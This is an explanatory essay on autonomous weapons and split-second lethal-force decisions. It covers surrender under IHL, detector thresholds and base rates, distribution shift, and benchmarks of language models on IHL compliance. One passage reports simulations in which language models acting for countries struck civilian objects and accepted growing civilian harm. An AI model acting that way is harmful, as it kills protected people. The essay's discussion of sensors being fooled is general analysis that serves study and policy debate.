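# Situational judgement in lethal force: surrender, friendly fire and civilians on the move

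## The decision to fire and what can change it

In war a soldier may lawfully kill some people and not others, and a person can move from one group to the other in less time than a weapon takes to arrive. The facts behind a decision to fire may therefore be out of date by the moment of impact. Armies have always faced this problem, but weapons that pick their own targets make it harder, because there may be nobody watching when the facts change. Three invented cases show what can happen between the decision and the strike.

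A soldier in a shallow trench hears a drone and looks up. It has turned towards him and is about four seconds away. He drops his rifle and raises both hands.

Before dawn, a machine-gun crew watches six armed figures come out of a tree line. The map shows no friendly unit within two kilometres, and the commander has told the crew to fire. Then the radio operator hears that a patrol from the next battalion lost its way an hour ago.

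A missile is on its way to a parked lorry full of artillery shells. The street was empty when the missile was launched, but now a child comes out of a doorway and runs towards the lorry.

In the trench, the soldier's intention changes. He wears the same uniform and stands in the same spot, and until he moved the enemy could lawfully shoot him. Now he means to stop fighting, but an attacker can only infer that from a gesture. With the patrol, the gun crew's information changes. The six were on the crew's side from the start, but the crew now has reason to think so. With the lorry, only the child's position changes. The lorry is as good a target as it was a moment ago and she was always a civilian, but because she has moved, the explosion will have a different effect.

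The attacker needs different information in each case. To spare the soldier, someone has to interpret a gesture. The gun crew needed the radio, and a sharper view of the tree line might not have helped them. To save the child, someone has to watch the street around the target as well as the target itself.

### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines the term this way in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The US Department of Defense adopted almost the same wording in 2012, as Schmitt and Thurnher record in *Out of the Loop* (2013).

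Governments have since moved towards a shared characterisation of autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed on a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The chair of the talks explained, in a United Nations transcript, that the working characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers intended. The chair also distinguished a particular enemy formation that soldiers have chosen from a category of targets, such as all tanks, from which the system chooses, and the characterisation still covers a weapon that has been given a category.

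An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, a set of characteristics such as shape, heat, speed or signal. A warship's close-in weapon system, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can fire automatically on objects whose speed and altitude fall within set limits. Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine explodes when it detects a presence or a touch, without anyone deciding that it should. In the ICRC's *What you need know about autonomous weapons*, Neil Davison, an adviser at the organisation, explains that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, and the person who activated the weapon does not know exactly who or what it will hit, or when.

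In each of the three cases, a simple target profile misses the fact that could change the decision to fire. A warm human shape in a trench matches the profile both before and after the soldier raises his hands. Six armed figures match it whichever army they belong to, and the lorry matches it whether or not a child is present. A designer can add rules to the profile, such as holding fire if a figure raises its arms or if anyone comes within thirty metres of the vehicle. Much of the dispute is about whether such rules work outside the laboratory, which has to be settled by testing.

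An autonomous weapon also makes the last human decision earlier. A soldier with a rifle decides a fraction of a second before the shot, but the user of an autonomous weapon decides at activation, which may be long before any strike. The ICRC holds that the attack legally begins at activation, while acknowledging that views differ. It concludes that the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active, and must allow for every relevant change that a person could reasonably foresee.

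### Who chooses the target and who can stop the attack

Weapons and targeting tools differ in how much they leave to a person, and public argument often runs them together.

With a remotely piloted weapon, a person picks the target and gives the command to fire. Software may help fly the aircraft or keep it steady in the wind without making the weapon autonomous.

Software that recommends targets sorts through imagery and other data and presents candidates to an officer, who approves or rejects them. The software doesn't fire weapons itself, and the ICRC leaves it outside its definition of autonomous weapons. Its weak point is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer who approves each suggestion in a few seconds makes the decision only formally.

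A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. Examples include the American Aegis and Patriot systems, which defend ships and ground sites against missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the only substantive difference between these systems and fully autonomous ones is that someone is monitoring them and can override them.

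Finally, there are autonomous weapons that no one can stop once they are active, such as the ordinary landmine. Ukrainian investigators think a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 was another, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026).

People in the field often call these arrangements "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", according to whether a person must act, may intervene or can do neither. These labels are not universally agreed legal categories, and the actual degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a force uses it and whether the operator can step in before the strike (Outlook India, 2026). Outlook India gives a Ukrainian interceptor drone as a borderline example. The operator selects an incoming attack drone and gives the order, and the interceptor can then guide itself to the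 target and engage it. Because a person chose the target, the self-guidance alone does not make the interceptor an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

Who chose a target and whether anyone can still call off the attack are separate questions. A pilot who fires a "fire and forget" missile has chosen the target, but the missile then attacks it without human involvement. If nobody can divert the missile, a child beside the target lorry is no better protected than if the weapon had chosen the lorry by itself. An operator who supervises an automatic defence system, by contrast, may be able to suspend an attack that no human chose. The case for keeping a person able to revise an attack has therefore always applied to many weapons that nobody would call autonomous.

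### Distinction and proportionality

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of what follows depends on two of its rules.

Distinction is the rule that a party may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A military objective is, roughly, an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage at the time. Suppose an army requisitions a baker's van to carry troops to the front. The other side may destroy the van while it is carrying soldiers, but not once the baker is delivering bread again, even though its shape and engine heat are the same. The rule also forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. This protects the soldier in the trench if his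 gesture meets the legal test for surrender.

The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An attacker can bomb the ammunition lorry in the earlier example on an empty road and harm nobody but the driver. If the same lorry is parked against a crowded market stall, the attacker gains no more by destroying it and would probably kill dozens of shoppers, which looks excessive for one load of shells.

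The proportionality rule applies to what the attacker expects beforehand, so a child who appears after launch does not make the launch unlawful. But her presence affects whether the attacker must now stop, because IHL requires everyone involved to do what is feasible to cancel an attack that has become unlawful. The attack might remain proportionate if the lorry carried rockets about to hit a city. The attacker would still have a separate duty to take feasible precautions, such as waiting ten seconds for her to pass, if possible.

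Neither rule does much for the lost patrol, because both exist chiefly to protect civilians and people who can no longer fight. The gun crew's own wish not to kill its comrades should save the patrol. In practice, though, friendly fire is like the other two cases in that somebody has to notice a new fact in time and act on it.

### The argument for keeping a person able to intervene

The claim that a human being should be able to call off an attack can be set out in four steps.

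1. Whether an attack is permissible can change within seconds, through facts about intention, identity or movement.
2. Weapons acting on target profiles do not reliably detect these changes.
3. A person watching can detect them and revise the decision.
4. So a person should keep the power to do so.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in November 2026 that machines cannot "assess context in the way humans can", according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. His statement makes one claim about machines and another about people, and each needs its own evidence.

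It is hard to deny that the permissibility of an attack can change in seconds. The ICRC makes this point about wounded and surrendering soldiers, and also gives a case where protection depends on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for profit keeps his protection from attack, but if he steals them to help the other side, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. Evidence could show that such changes matter less often than the argument suggests. The ICRC accepts that some targets, such as enemy submarines and military radars, do not become civilian objects between a weapon's activation and its strike. Militaries typically use today's autonomous weapons against targets of that sort, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator supervising. If militaries kept to this practice, rapid change would be possible but of little consequence.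 It would also matter less if records showed that people's status seldom changes between the decision to fire and the impact. However, the ICRC sees practice moving towards more kinds of target and towards loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive on a target once one is chosen.

**Detection by the weapon.** The ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon could tell a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it, since the two movements may produce similar sensor data. It also warns that a weapon set to attack the utility trucks enemy soldiers use may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Both arguments are based on how target profiles work, and good trial results could overturn them. The trials would have to use people and places unlike those in the training data, include enemies trying to deceive the system, and count both wrongful attacks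 and wrongful refusals to fire. Schmitt and Thurnher reasonably objected in 2013 that critics ignored likely progress in the technology. They also wrote that no such weapons had gone beyond the design stage, but reports from Ukraine indicate that this is no longer true.

The word "reliably" also needs a standard. Neither weapons nor soldiers will detect every surrender, so the useful comparison is between a machine and the person who would otherwise decide, in the same situation and with the same few seconds.

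**Detection by a person.** A person watching can sometimes notice a change. To do so reliably, they need a view of the right place, enough time, a working link to the weapon and some understanding of both the weapon and its surroundings. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that systems may have to run at human speed for this to be realistic. A record of people who had the view and the time and still got it wrong would be evidence against the claim that a person can do this reliably. The ICRC concedes that judging a person's status is already complex for humans. Relying on software can also make human judgement worse. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that Pentagon investigators faulted excessive reliance on Maven, Palantir's AI targeting system, in the American war on Iran, along with flawed intelligence and outdated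 imagery.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) finds that nearly every critique of these weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human, and he rejects that idea. If he is right, human superiority in the decision to fire has to be shown rather than assumed.

Keeping a person involved has drawbacks, so someone could accept everything so far and still resist the conclusion. Schmitt and Thurnher note that a remotely operated aircraft can need a large crew (they cite an estimate of at least fifty-five people for a single Predator drone), that an enemy can jam the link, and that combat may become too fast for operators to follow. They add that a ban could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones. Figures showing that civilians fared worse overall when operators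 kept the power to intervene would count heavily against the conclusion. The ICRC responds that a weapon's speed is not in itself an excuse. It says the law may require an attacker to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm by leaving time for a person to step in.

States can also disagree about what the power involves. Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text states agreed in September 2026 affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript, that it does not read such language as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. An operator who could stop a weapon but was not watching it would have been little help to the soldier in the trench.

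An operator who can only stop a weapon's attacks can spare people, but he will sometimes call off a lawful attack that his own side badly needed. An operator who can also override the weapon when it is holding fire might kill someone whom the software had correctly ruled out as a target. If that happened often, it would be a reason to withhold the override while keeping the stop button.

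## Why a trained model can miss what matters in a scene

An autonomous weapon that uses a camera to find soldiers or vehicles generally needs a trained model, a program that engineers have adjusted on many example images until its answers match the labels people gave those images. Such models are fairly good at finding people and vehicles, but worse at recognising that a man is surrendering or that a child is about to run towards a lorry. Many weapons would never be designed to recognise either.

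### From the camera to the attack

The camera on a small attack drone searching a trench line takes perhaps thirty pictures a second. Each picture is a grid of numbers recording brightness and colour, or heat if the camera is thermal. A detector scans the grid and draws a box around any patch that may contain an object. These patches are often tiny. *MM-UAVBench* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on footage from real drones in which the box around a person covered 0.2% of the frame on average. At the footage's average resolution, that is about 3,350 pixels, or a square 58 pixels wide, and a raised hand would fill a few dozen pixels at most.

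The model then gives each box a score for every class it learned in training, such as soldier, civilian or lorry. One common method computes a raw number $z$ for each class and turns these numbers into scores that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw numbers are 4 for soldier, 1 for civilian and 0 for lorry, the score for soldier comes out at about 0.94.

The score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 the weapon treats this box as a target, and with 0.95 it doesn't. With a lower threshold, the weapon detects more of the soldiers who are there, but it also mistakes more farmers and shadows for soldiers.

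Tracking software links the boxes from one picture to the next, so the drone follows one man instead of treating him as a new person thirty times a second. If the weapon attacks, its guidance system steers to keep the tracked box in the middle of the picture until impact.

A drone can track a target and steer into it without rechecking what the target is. In a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre described a demonstration he had watched in Ukraine. A pilot chose a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew into the target. The software locked onto some pixels and kept them centred, without using sophisticated machine learning. A drone of this kind would still have hit a man who dropped his rifle after it locked onto him.

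A more elaborate drone could classify the box again in every picture during its dive. That would help the soldier in the trench only if "surrendering" were one of the classes, or if raising his hands lowered the score for "soldier", which there's no particular reason to expect.

### What labelled pictures can teach

A model can easily learn to recognise a tank from labelled pictures because the label describes what is in the picture. Someone can label a photograph of a tank without knowing what happened a minute earlier, two people will nearly always choose the same label, and an army can collect thousands of examples. Learning to recognise a soldier is harder but still possible where soldiers wear uniforms and carry rifles. However, the picture doesn't contain the person's legal status, which can change with context and conduct, as Kayser and Pletsch (2023) point out in *Increasing complexity*,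 written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

Whether someone is surrendering depends on what happens before and after the picture is taken. A man with both arms above his head may be surrendering, signalling to a friend or about to throw something. A few seconds of video would rule out some of these possibilities, but would not always settle which is right. Other evidence may be out of frame, such as a loudspeaker calling on soldiers in the trench to surrender, or a second soldier with a rifle round the corner.

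The label "is about to walk into the blast" has an extra difficulty because it describes something that hasn't happened yet. A person labelling old footage can play it forward and see where the child went, but the model has to predict this from her direction and speed, which it can't observe if she is still behind the door.

Tests by Dai and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters in practice. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions about drone footage to sixteen models that accept both images and text. The table shows the best score any model achieved on each task.

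| Task | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Describing attributes of the scene | 90% | 90% |
| Counting (one of two counting tasks) | 49% | 42% |
| Classifying the orientation of vehicles | 52% | 82% |
| Analysing intent | 58% | 89% |
| Predicting what happens next | 73% | 100% |

On most of these questions a guess would be right about a quarter of the time. The models match or beat people where the answer is visible at a glance, but fall well behind on questions about direction, purpose and what happens next. The pattern has exceptions, such as assessing damage from events like fire and flood, where the best model scored 49% against 88% for people even though the task doesn't require inferring anyone's intentions. The human scores come from only a tenth of the questions, and all sixteen models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, some of the mistakes are worrying for a weapon, such as confusing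 attackers with defenders and picking out the wrong person as the main actor in a scene.

A larger and more recent test supports this. *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general-purpose models on eleven kinds of task using drone images. Most of the models struggled with a group of spatial questions that included which way a pedestrian is facing. A weapon that is supposed to stop for the child running towards the lorry must at least be able to tell this. Larger models weren't consistently better at the spatial questions, and models tended to favour particular directions whatever the picture contained.

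### Rare events and changed conditions

A model learns most about whatever its training data contain most of, and surrenders are probably a small part of any collection of combat footage. Suppose one training clip in a hundred shows a surrender. A model that labels every clip "fighting" will be right 99% of the time, so ordinary training does little to teach it the difference. Engineers can give surrender clips more weight in training or repeat them. But repeating a clip of one man climbing out of a trench in summer won't teach a model to recognise a wounded man who can raise only one arm.

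Getting more examples is not straightforward either. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) proposed training a model on drone footage from social media and military archives to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. Some of the stills they printed as examples show wounded or dead soldiers, and others show soldiers hiding. A man lying still in a ditch could be wounded, dead or hiding, and whoever labels the picture may have to guess which, in which case the model learns to reproduce the guess.

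Public collections of drone video are large but draw on few people. *UAV-Human*, a collection for studying human behaviour from the air, contains 67,428 video sequences of only 119 people, according to *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025).

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. Smoke can cause one by hiding an arm or a rifle. Winter clothing changes a soldier's outline and the heat that a thermal camera picks up. On a new front, the enemy may wear different uniforms, and local farmers may drive vehicles that resemble army lorries on the old front. There appears to be no public test of a surrender detector under these or any other conditions, although armies may have tests they haven't published.

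Models trained to recognise human actions from one range of camera angles can be much less accurate at steeper ones. In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise 155 actions in drone videos where the camera pointed no more than 30 degrees below the horizontal. They then tested the models on 3,100 new videos at similar angles and 3,100 at more than 40 degrees. Both test sets contained the same number of videos of each action, so a different mix of actions can't explain a difference in scores. One strong model, MViTv2-B, fell from 66% correct to 34%. X3D-M, which scored highest at the familiar angles, fell to 25% at the steep ones. A correction method that Xia and colleagues designed for the problem raised the steep-angle score only to about 36%.

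Some of the fall may be due to a different drone and different backgrounds, which the researchers used when they shot nearly all of the 981 videos they added to the steep-angle set. The result still matters for weapons because, within a single attack, a drone can first detect a man from far away at a shallow angle and be looking almost straight down at him a few seconds later. From there, his raised arms point towards the camera and take up very little of the picture.

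### Deception and misplaced confidence

Smoke and winter affect a model by accident, but an enemy will look for whatever confuses it and use it. Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* recounts the best-known example, a test by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story.

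For six days, a group of US Marines walked around in front of a system to train it to detect people approaching a squad. On the seventh day they tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. They had little natural cover because the sensor stood in an exposed position, as WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) notes. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and carried it in front of him. The system had learned to find people who were walking, so it missed these Marines, who did not look like they were walking.

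This story involves one system and eight people on one day. Scharre himself said that it didn't reflect what AI could do in 2023, and it reflects today's AI even less. It is still useful for interpreting test results, because an accuracy figure averages over the situations the testers happened to choose, while an enemy can choose the ones where the model does worst.

The Marines wanted the system to overlook them. An enemy might also want a weapon to detect something that isn't there, such as a surrender. Feigning surrender to kill is perfidy, which IHL forbids. But a force that loses soldiers to fake surrenders will be tempted to make its weapons less likely to hold fire, which will endanger people who really are surrendering. Ayeza Areej warns in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that if a model keeps learning after deployment, an enemy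 could use camouflage and electronic warfare to distort the data it learns from. She adds that the autonomous attacks reported from Ukraine so far did not involve weapons that learn this way.

A model can also give a high score to a wrong answer. In the earlier example, raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 produced a score of 0.94 for soldier. Suppose the box now contains something unlike any training picture, and the raw numbers fall to 1 for soldier, −2 for civilian and −3 for lorry. The evidence for all three classes is weaker, but the score for soldier is still 0.94 because the formula uses only the differences between the numbers. The score therefore shows only that soldier fits better than the other two classes, even if none of them fits well. Some detectors score each class separately, so every score can be low at once, but ordinary training does not guarantee low scores for an unfamiliar scene.

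A confidence threshold only blocks attacks with low scores, so it doesn't stop mistakes with high scores. People make the problem worse when they watch a system do one task well and assume it can do similar ones, which Scharre calls "mistaking performance for competence." There seems to be no public data on how often military target-recognition software gives high scores to unfamiliar scenes.

### A surrender detector in numbers

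Suppose an army builds a detector to flag people who are surrendering, and the weapon holds fire whenever the detector flags someone. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

If 10 of 1,000 enemy soldiers are surrendering, a detector that catches 95% of surrenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will, on average, flag 9.5 soldiers correctly and 9.9 wrongly (1% of the other 990). About half of its flags are wrong, even though both error rates look small, because soldiers who are not surrendering outnumber those who are by 99 to 1.

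In general, if a fraction $r$ of the people are surrendering, and the detector catches a fraction $s$ of them and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, then the chance that a flag is right is

$$\frac{sr}{sr + f(1-r)}$$

The value depends heavily on $r$. If a front is collapsing and 100 of the 1,000 are surrendering, the same detector raises 95 correct flags and 9 wrong ones. An army that based its response to flags on that week would trust them far too much a month later, when few people are surrendering.

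The detector produces a surrender score, and moving the threshold for a flag reduces either missed surrenders or false flags but increases the other. The table adds results for a stricter and a looser threshold, then for the original threshold when there is smoke in the scene.

| Setting | Surrenders caught | Surrenders missed | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 89% |
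| Original threshold (95% and 1%) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| Low threshold (99% and 5%) | 9.9 | 0.1 | 49.5 | 17% |
| Original threshold in smoke (70% and 1%) | 7.0 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 41% |

Lowering the threshold from high to the original level spares 1.5 more surrendering people but adds about nine false flags, or roughly six for each person spared. Lowering it again, to the low threshold, spares another 0.4 of a person and adds nearly forty false flags, or about a hundred per person spared. With each false flag, the weapon spares an enemy who is still fighting and may kill someone a minute later.

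The detector misses 3 surrendering people in smoke, compared with 0.5 without it. The army might not notice, because the total number of flags falls only from 19.4 to 16.9 and the weapon's records list the missed people as ordinary enemy soldiers. Someone would have to review footage of the attacks that went ahead to discover the problem.

There is a simple rule for where to put the threshold if someone is willing to compare the two harms. Let $M$ be the harm of killing a person who is surrendering, $F$ the harm of sparing one who is fighting, and $p$ the probability that this person is surrendering. Holding fire does less expected harm when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which is the same as

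$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If killing a surrendering man is nineteen times as bad as sparing a fighter, the weapon should hold fire whenever the probability of surrender is above 5%. Choosing that ratio is a question of law and policy that more data won't answer. The rule also requires the model's scores to be real probabilities, meaning that about one in twenty people who score 5% really are surrendering. The rule fails with an overconfident model, which may give a score of 0.1% to a surrender that looks unlike those in its training data.

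How much a false flag matters depends on what the weapon does next. If a missile has to destroy itself, each false flag wastes the missile and perhaps the chance to attack at all. A loitering munition that can circle for ten seconds and look again loses much less. If a flag only sends the picture to an operator, the operator has to make about 19 checks per 1,000 encounters at the original threshold and about 59 at the low one. The extra checks may be well worth making to catch more surrenders.

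### The case for newer models

Many of these problems come from using a fixed list of classes, which newer models don't need. A vision-language model takes a picture or video and a question in ordinary words, and answers in words. An operator could ask whether a man in a trench is surrendering even if no engineer had created a class for surrender. The model's training may have included news footage, films and written accounts of soldiers surrendering, which are far more varied than anything an army could film on a training ground.

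Some researchers were optimistic even before these models became common. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) listed recognising protected symbols and basic signs of surrender among problems that range from easy to difficult "but not impossible". It showed a standard detector finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This was one of the easy problems, because a red cross is a fixed shape made to be conspicuous.

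*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes a gesture-recognition system for rescue drones, published by Liu and Szirányi in 2021, and uses it to test whether language models can find weaknesses in research methods. The software finds each person, reduces the body to a skeleton of key points, follows the skeleton through the video and assigns it to one of ten gestures, including "Attention", which starts an interaction with the drone, and "Cancel", which ends it. Using skeletons makes the system less sensitive to the background, which should help with some distribution shifts. A surrender detector could have the same architecture, but the people it has to recognise may be lying down, half buried or unaware of any agreed signal, and enemies would have a reason to imitate one.

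Even small models can do well on drone footage with the right training. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) presents a model with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that runs on board the drone. Across five perception tasks, it performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a far larger OpenAI model. When asked to find an object from a description, it got 67% right against GPT-5.5's 62%. Wu and colleagues further trained two existing models on drone images, which raised their multiple-choice scores by about 18 percentage points. In their tests, models with better perception also tended strongly to reason better about what was going on. If that link is causal, sharper cameras and more drone footage might also improve how well models judge intentions.

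These are real gains, and the 2025 scores are probably not a permanent limit. But none of these tests involved surrender, and some of the remaining errors are large for a weapon. *OpenFlyV2*'s distance estimates were off by an average of 47 metres, or 27% of the true distance. GPT-5.5 was worse, at 53 metres. A weapon designed to hold fire when anyone comes within 30 metres of a lorry would need much more accurate measurements, perhaps from a laser or radar. Even after extra training, Wu and colleagues' models trailed the best commercial model on pure reasoning questions and still had difficulty with fine spatial judgement.

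Even when a weapon identifies the scene correctly, it must still apply the law to it. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on this second step. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and included legal problems such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. Each model recommended a course of action, and the researchers counted how often the recommendations complied with IHL where a legal constraint applied.

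| Type of model | Compliance with IHL |
|---|---|
| Three commercial models (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 85–92% |
| Three large open models | 76–82% |
| Three small models that can run on a laptop | 31–39% |

The commercial models' scores are impressive for a task that people also get wrong, but Li and colleagues didn't consider them good enough for autonomous use. The facts were set out in writing, yet most violations happened because a model failed to recognise that a legal constraint applied. Models seldom identified a constraint and then ignored it. Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced violations.

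The scores warrant some caution because three of the nine language models under test also did the marking, using checklists written by military law experts. The scenarios also concern plans for whole engagements, and they include in writing the facts that a drone would have to extract from pixels. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle the four seconds in the trench.

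Size and speed are the bigger obstacles. The commercial models run in data centres, which a drone can't reach once it has lost its link. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a gaming laptop, where they took between 17 and 31 seconds per decision against a limit of 5 seconds. Compressing the models to make them faster cut compliance further, in one case from 31% to 7.5%. A model that had to answer only "hold" or "attack" would be quicker than one writing out a plan. *OpenFlyV2* suggests that specialised training can make up for small size in perception, but it is not yet known whether it can do so for legal judgement.

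In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) acted for countries and chose targets over many turns. All three attacked civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected deaths rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test that asks a model one question at a time would not reveal this increase.

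DARPA's Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme is meant to produce better tests of how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations. Its researchers are building software that generates many variations on a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. In its call for proposals, DARPA asks for a breakdown of the relevant values, methods for testing a system against them, ways to quantify the results and a prototype that does the evaluation. ExecutiveGov reports that seven organisations won research contracts. One of them, CoVar, received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024).

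This comes close to a test of the argument about surrender, because a generator could vary the smoke, the clothing and the gesture one at a time and record when a system's answer changes. No results seem to be public yet. DARPA's account of the programme also emphasises following the commander's intent, but a system could score well on that and still be poor at recognising when the intended attack has become unlawful.

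### Holding fire when unsure

A weapon doesn't have to interpret every scene correctly if it can refrain from attacking in the ones it can't interpret. A designer could use two thresholds instead of one, so that the weapon attacks only when the score for a lawful target is very high, holds fire when it is low, and refers anything in between to an operator.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) set out an early version of this idea as a list of switching rules for autonomous weapons. One rule lets the weapon carry out attacks that its users have approved in advance. If an attack is neither approved nor forbidden, the weapon gives a human operator the option to carry it out. If a target complies with a demand to surrender, the weapon keeps tracking it but doesn't attack. The rules don't specify how the weapon would detect a surrender.

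Hinck and colleagues have a fuller proposal for that step. Their model would use ordinary and thermal cameras, estimate each person's posture and classify each person as protected or not. On finding someone who may be protected, a drone could ask its operator for confirmation or refuse by itself to drop its payload. They also suggest that the software could instead recognise people taking part in combat and exclude everyone else. The drone would then not attack in an unfamiliar scene, provided the model gave the scene a low score. They didn't build or test the system.

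Reversing the question is the most promising part of the design. The somersaulting Marines defeated a system that had to detect people to protect its squad. If the software had been controlling a weapon that fired only on people it recognised, the same failure would have spared them. A weapon that overlooks people behaving unusually is much safer for civilians and surrendering soldiers than one that fires on them. The risk falls on the army using the weapon, because an enemy who discovers what the software fails to recognise can approach undetected, for example under a cardboard box.

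Confident mistakes would still get past both thresholds. Engineers can reduce this risk by running several separately trained models and having the system hold fire when their outputs differ, or by adding a check that compares each new scene with the training data. Models with the same gaps in their training may still give the same wrong answer.

Asking an operator requires a working link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. In his 2024 talk, Scharre said that jamming by both sides in Ukraine was destroying large numbers of drones and pushing developers towards software that can finish an attack alone. Areej recounts a Ukrainian developer's claim, reported in June 2026, that ten drones without a communications link had identified and attacked targets using onboard software, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In uncertain cases, a drone without a link can only attack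 or hold fire, and its makers have to decide which before it takes off.

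## Recognising that someone has surrendered

Anyone building a surrender detector must first decide what counts as surrender. The main legal rule is Article 41 of *Additional Protocol 1*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacking a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. A person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that he can't defend himself. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

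Customary law has nearly the same rule, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states and generally binds states that never joined the treaty. The lawyer Russell Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, found that neither the treaties nor most military manuals explain what a soldier has to do for his surrender to take legal effect. He worked out the conditions from manuals, official reports and the few incidents on record.

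### What Article 41 requires

An attacker who never looked can still break the rule, because it covers people whom the attacker should have recognised as surrendering. Buchan takes the test to be whether a reasonable combatant in the same circumstances would have noticed the surrender. It may be unreasonable to expect a soldier attacking at speed and at night to notice. A commander who has the enemy pinned down at a distance may have to check through binoculars or night-vision goggles before opening fire, if they are available and the delay wouldn't compromise the military aim.

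In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through Iraqi defences and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who had tried to surrender. An American report on the incident called the issue "one of reasonableness". It argued that a soldier who fights to the last possible moment takes the risk that nobody will see his surrender, or be able to halt the assault in time. The US was judging its own troops, but Buchan adopts the same standard.

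How this standard applies to a weapon that nobody is aiming is less clear. If the weapon is compared with a soldier standing in its place, a weapon that can't detect a raised hand fails whenever the soldier would have seen it. If the standard is applied instead to the person who activated the weapon an hour earlier, he could hardly have noticed any surrender, and the question becomes whether he should have used that weapon there at all.

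The person surrendering has to make his intention clear. Buchan quotes the official commentary on Article 41, which describes the usual way as laying down one's weapons and raising one's hands. It adds that a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his arms even if he is still carrying weapons. A detector that treated any visible rifle as proof of fighting would misclassify him.

Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, recount *Korbely v. Hungary*, a case that depended on whether an insurgent had clearly surrendered. During the Budapest uprising of October 1956, Tamás Kaszás, an insurgent leader with a handgun hidden in his coat, confronted a group of officers. Another insurgent told him to give up the gun. A heated quarrel followed, Kaszás drew the gun, and the officers' men shot him. In 2008 the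 European Court of Human Rights was not convinced that he had laid down his arms, because a person who wants to surrender must at the very least raise his hands. The judges could decide that he had not clearly surrendered without knowing what he meant to do with the gun.

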